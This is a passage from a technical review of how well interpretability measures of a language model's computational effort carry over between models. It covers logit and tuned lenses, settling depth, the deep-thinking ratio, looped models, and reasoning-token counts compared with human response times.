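Lu and colleagues found that confidence starts to rise at different depths in different models. With a focal depth of 1, the rise began around layer 10 in Llama3-8B and layer 30 in Qwen2.5-3B. The table shows the refinement area, Ω, for the same easy general-knowledge questions, first with the logit lens and then with the focal depth they chose for each model.

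| Model | Ω with the logit lens | Ω with the chosen focal depth |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.66 | 2.55 |
| Llama3-8B | 1.00 | 2.99 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.11 | 6.11 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 2.39 | 7.23 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3.59 | 2.50 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.68 | 1.86 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.66 | 2.62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.52 | 2.13 |

The rank correlation between the columns is −0.5, so a model that ranks high in apparent effort with one setting tends to rank low with the other. Neither the values nor the ranking of models is reliable. The relation to difficulty carries over much better, since harder datasets had a larger Ω in almost every comparison across all eight models.

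The Extraneous Load Score has a similar limitation. Each model has its own classifier, so a score of 0.8 in two models doesn't imply equal harm. Researchers can compare models using the version that Gupta and colleagues trained to predict drops in accuracy, but only after measuring those drops in each new model.

StALT needs no training, but its units are arbitrary. In most current transformers, each layer rescales the hidden state to a standard size, computes an update from it, and adds the update to the original:

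$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell\big(\text{Norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Suppose an engineer doubles the token embeddings and every update. All the hidden states double, but the rescaling cancels the doubling before each layer and before the final prediction. The model behaves exactly as before, yet the distances between its hidden states double, and StALT roughly doubles.

### The tokeniser still matters

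Most of these measures use predictions over the model's own vocabulary and average the results over tokens, so they also depend on the tokeniser. For example, if 15 of the 100 tokens in an answer are deep-thinking tokens, the ratio is 0.15. If another tokeniser splits the same answer into 130 tokens, and the 30 extra tokens are word endings that settle early, the ratio falls to 0.115.

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used the tuned lens to follow correct answers to factual questions through the 32 layers of Pythia-6.9B. In three-token answers, such as "New York City", the first token emerged around layer 27 on average, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Splitting a name into more tokens can therefore add tokens that settle in earlier layers.

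Single-token answers emerged around layer 15, much earlier than the first token of a longer answer. The researchers suggest that a longer answer requires the model to anticipate the tokens that follow. Frequency could also explain the difference, because tokenisers tend to give common names their own token.

Counting deep-thinking tokens per byte would prevent word endings that settle early from diluting the result. The count would be 15 for the same text in both versions of the example. But this corrects for differences between tokenisers less completely than bits per byte does, because a word that settles late could still count once with one tokeniser and three times with another.

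### Does the relation to accuracy carry over?

Chen and colleagues' results show how far the ratio's relation to accuracy carries over from one model to another. They can't show whether two models rank the same texts in the same order, because the ratio was calculated on each model's own answers. The table summarizes the correlations for each model across four benchmarks.

| Model and reasoning setting | Average correlation | Lowest correlation |
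|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, low | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium | 0.23 | −0.19 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 0.48 | −0.66 |

Every average is positive, but the averages for the three settings of GPT-OSS-20B, which share the same parameters and tokeniser, range from 0.23 to 0.83. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking, the correlation was 0.86 on AIME 2025 and −0.66 on the previous year's competition, AIME 2024. Correlations over five bins are noisy, so some of this variation is probably chance. Using the ratio to select answers still requires testing it first on the same model and kind of question.

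*On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025), an earlier study of a similar measure, found the opposite relation. It used the tuned lens to measure how late five models committed to an answer. Later commitment correlated with wrong answers in 97% of its comparisons, although 80% of the correlations were below 0.3. The models were older and had no reasoning training, such as Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-13B, which may explain the difference. Because the results conflict, neither late nor early commitment is a general sign of a correct answer.

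### Lenses work better for some models than others

The logit lens was developed on GPT-2, where it works reasonably well. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* found that the lens worked badly for GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT-125M. In an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, the predictions made no sense before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top prediction in more than half of the layers was often the token the model had just processed.

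The same paper measured how far the lens favors some tokens over others. Let $\bar p(v)$ be the average probability that the final layer gives to token $v$ over a large sample of text, and $\bar q_\ell(v)$ the average that the lens gives it at layer $\ell$. The bias is the relative entropy between the two:

$$\text{bias}_\ell = \sum_v \bar p(v)\,\log_2\frac{\bar p(v)}{\bar q_\ell(v)}$$

For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias was 4 to 5 bits, so the lens typically underestimated the probability of the tokens the model uses by a factor of 16 to 32. The bias between the final predictions of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B, two models of very different sizes, was only 0.0068 bits.

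A large bias in the logit lens can make every prediction appear to settle late. Relative entropy is convex, so its average over individual tokens can't be smaller than the bias. Even if GPT-Neo had all the information for its predictions by layer 5, the logit lens would still show an average gap of at least 4 bits in any later layer where the bias was at least 4 bits. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is also convex, so a model with a large bias could have a high deep-thinking ratio for reasons unrelated to effort.

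The problem also affects current models. Lu and colleagues found that the logit lens gave meaningful words for Qwen2.5-7B only at the last layer. Chen and colleagues used the same lens on Qwen3-30B-Thinking, which has the second-lowest average correlation in the table above. The lens may partly explain that low correlation, but they didn't repeat the analysis with a tuned lens.

The choice of lens can greatly change how much a model seems to have done by a given layer. *Darkness Visible* (2026) compared the two lenses on a 12-layer model, using 204,800 tokens. The table shows how often each lens's top prediction was the correct next token.

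| Layers completed | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.9% | 10.7% |
| 6 | 8.6% | 16.2% |
| 9 | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| 12 | 39.0% | 39.0% |

Halfway through, the model has reached 22% of its final accuracy according to the logit lens and 42% according to the tuned lens.

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues checked the tuned lens against an experiment that doesn't need a lens. They had models answer multiple-choice questions with the letters A to D, and replaced the hidden state at one layer with the hidden state from a different task, where the answer was "positive" or "negative". The model still answered with a letter if they did this in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" if they did it in a late one. The layer where the answer changes marks the point where the model has narrowed its prediction to the valid options.

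The tuned lens located this point correctly in GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B, but placed it too late in Llama3-8B. In the middle layers of Llama3-8B, the leading candidates included lowercase versions of the letters and "neutral", which wasn't an option. The model had already identified the kind of answer, but the definition required the exact tokens.

Some findings hold with both the logit lens and the tuned lens. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared rare and frequent tokens in five Pythia models, and the rare ones settled in later layers in all five. The gap measured with the tuned lens was 0.73 to 1.25 times the gap measured with the logit lens. This is good evidence that an ordering can carry over within one model family, but the size of the gap didn't carry over. With the logit lens, it was 0.4 of 6 layers in Pythia-70M (about 7% of the depth) and 7 of 24 layers in Pythia-1.4B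 (about 29%). *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which studies when an open model can help explain a closed one, also got similar results after switching lenses, but it describes this check as exploratory.

A newer lens may not work better on every model. *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* tested a lens that Anthropic developed to correct the misalignment between early and late layers. The older logit lens performed better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. GPT-2 is a favorable case for the logit lens, so this result doesn't show that the newer lens fails on other models.

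A tuned lens trained on LLaMA-13B worked almost as well on Vicuna-13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, as a lens trained on Vicuna itself. Researchers can therefore use one lens to compare a base model with its fine-tuned version, although they would need to check that the lens still works after heavier fine-tuning.

### Does settling late mean more work?

Even with a perfect lens, a late change in the prediction might be a small adjustment. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, studied this mainly in Llama 3.1 70B by skipping one layer at a time and measuring how much the updates from later layers changed. Those updates changed a lot when the skipped layer was in the first half of the model and little when it was in the second half, although skipping a second-half layer still affected the current prediction.

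In another test, they skipped a layer only for the earlier part of a text and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping layers in the second half of the model had little effect, except for a few near the top. They conclude that the first half of the model gathers information and may build on intermediate results, while the second half mostly refines the probabilities for the next token.

The deep-thinking ratio is the share of tokens whose predictions settle in roughly the last 15% of layers. If Csordás and colleagues are right, these layers mostly refine a prediction after earlier layers have computed its main parts. A high ratio could then show that many predictions needed late refinement but give little information about the calculation that produced them.

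Csordás and colleagues also tested whether harder problems use more layers. They calculated an average layer number, weighting each layer by its effect on later tokens. This depth score didn't increase with the difficulty of MATH problems or with the number of facts a model had to combine to answer a question. In an arithmetic example, later steps of the calculation didn't take place in later layers.

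These results seem to conflict with those of Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, who conclude that harder predictions use more depth. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, determiners such as "the" first became the top prediction around layer 5, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so around layer 20. But the two groups measured different things. The depth score measures which layers affect later tokens, so it can miss work that affects only the current one. The tuned lens, which Gupta, Yeung and colleagues used, shows when the current prediction becomes readable, which may be after the model already has the information it needs.

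Frequency also complicates the result about determiners. In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the tuned lens's top predictions were among the ten most common tokens. A default guess of "the" will sometimes be right by luck, and the prediction then appears to have settled in the first layer. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues retrained the lens with "the" counting for a thousandth as much, and "the" was still a very common early guess. This suggests that the guesses come from the hidden states rather than from how they trained the lens, but it doesn't show that an early correct guess reflects any processing of the text.

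The pattern for multi-token facts also changed when the answer was wrong, and the first token of a longer answer no longer took more layers to settle than a single-token answer. If settling depth measures effort, a model may do less work when it recalls the wrong fact, as the researchers suggest. Calibrating the measure only on correct answers would then be a mistake.

Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the hidden states of a deeper Qwen model from those of a shallower one, and layers at the same relative depth matched best. Layer 20 of 40 in one model would correspond to layer 40 of 80 in the other. This supports using a depth fraction rather than a layer number to align models. But if the deeper model spreads the same computation over more layers, passing through 20 extra layers before a prediction settles doesn't mean that it did more work.

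### What could serve as a yardstick?

Researchers have tested process measures against task difficulty, accuracy and human response times, but a model's effort can easily fail to match any of these. A model may stop early on a hard problem, take a long time to reach a wrong answer, or instantly recall a fact that takes a person several seconds.

A better test would use a model that varies how much computation it does. Adaptive computation time, a method from 2016, lets a network learn how many steps to take before giving an output. Recurrent-depth models, also called looped models, pass a hidden state through the same block of layers repeatedly. Researchers can count the loops until the state stops changing and compare that number with attention entropy, perplexity or settling depth in the same model.

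The count needs a rule for when the state has settled, such as a loop changing it by less than 0.1 units. Suppose the first loop changes the state by 8 units. If each later loop makes half the change of the one before, the change first falls below 0.1 at loop 8. If each makes 99% of the previous change, that happens at loop 438, and if the state keeps cycling between different values, it never happens.

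A loop count is a good measure of effort only for models that reliably settle. *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (2026) studied small looped models on puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes, and some never settled. On mazes, whether training produced a model that settled depended on its random starting values. The same tests placed Huginn-3.5B, a much larger looped language model and the largest tested, in a "marginal" group rather than among the models that settle.

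More loops also don't always mean more useful work, because the loop count measures all the computation a model performs, including any it wastes. *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* found that both looped models and models that write out their reasoning can get worse with more computation. One reasoning model's accuracy fell from 82% to 0% with a larger token budget.

Another count is the number of layers that process each token in Raposo and colleagues' transformer, where some tokens skip layers. But each layer that can be skipped processes a fixed share of the tokens, so the total computation is the same for an easy text and a hard text of equal length. The count is therefore useful only for comparing tokens within a text.

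### Reasoning tokens and human response times

The number of reasoning tokens is the easiest measure of variable computation to obtain, and there is good evidence that these tokens help models solve problems. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) sorted MATH problems by the number of equations involved, a rough measure of the number of steps. Without written reasoning, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model correctly answered 45.5% of the problems with one equation and 15.4% of those with seven or more. With written reasoning, its accuracy stayed between 82% and 88% at every level.

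Average output length rose from 558 tokens for problems with one equation to 839 for those with seven or more. These averages make the relation look much stronger than it is for individual problems, where the rank correlation between the number of equations and the number of tokens was only 0.22.

Models differ greatly in how many tokens they use. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), average output on logic puzzles rose from roughly 4,000–11,000 tokens at the easiest level to 20,000–61,000 at the hardest, depending on the model. Kimi K2 consistently used the most tokens but was no more accurate than GPT-5, which used the fewest. A token count from one model doesn't carry over to another, but every model generally used more tokens on harder puzzles.

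*GIM* (2026), a benchmark that combines several kinds of reasoning, reports the same pattern for essentially every model. Its plot shows less than that, because it averages token counts over all models and includes the prompt. If harder questions have longer prompts, the total would rise even if the answers stayed the same length.

De Varda and colleagues argued in 2025 that problems requiring more thinking from people also require more from reasoning models, as measured by the number of reasoning tokens. Several researchers published objections, and de Varda and colleagues maintained in reply that written reasoning can account for how much thinking people need without being a faithful record of how the model reached its answer. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) found a similar relation for content moderation decisions, but it also cautioned that such correlations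 don't show that people and models reason in the same way.

*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports a more careful positive result. Abductive reasoning means choosing the best explanation for some facts. People took longer to answer longer questions, with a correlation of 0.67, so the researchers removed the effect of prompt length from both response times and reasoning tokens. A clear relation between the two remained for GPT-OSS-120B. Measuring prompt length in words instead of tokens didn't change the ordering of the models, so the choice of tokeniser made little difference.

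*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) varied the reasoning setting of two GPT-OSS models and found that it didn't change how closely token counts followed human effort. This stability is useful in a measure, but both models come from one family. The paper suggests that settling depth, as Chen and colleagues measure it, might capture effort better than token counts.

The relation was much less consistent for made-up words. *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) used two experiments in which Italian speakers chose which of two options was closer in meaning to a target. The target was a real word and the options were made up in one experiment, and the reverse in the other. Each experiment had 50 questions and 60 participants. The paper compared participants' average response times with the number of reasoning tokens o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 produced under two prompts, a plain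 one and one that asked the model to answer as a young Italian speaker.

| Model and prompt | Made-up options | Real options |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, plain | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| o4-mini, Italian speaker | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1, plain | −0.10 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek-R1, Italian speaker | 0.21 | −0.05 |

Only the correlation of 0.28 was statistically significant (p = 0.046), and eight independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance about a third of the time. The researchers also compared token counts with how evenly people's answers were split. o4-mini had significant correlations of 0.34 and 0.29 when the options were real words, but DeepSeek-R1 had no significant correlations in either experiment.

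These results show that token counts don't follow human effort in every task, but with only 50 questions, the experiment would detect a true correlation of 0.3 just over half the time. The models also had little basis for their answers. Across three runs, o4-mini gave the same answer every time on only 16% to 32% of the questions, while coin flips would do so on 25%. The tokeniser may be part of the cause, as the researchers suggest. GPT-4o's tokeniser splits the made-up word "silargloipe" into "sil", "arg", "lo" and "ipe", none of which is a meaningful part of an Italian word.
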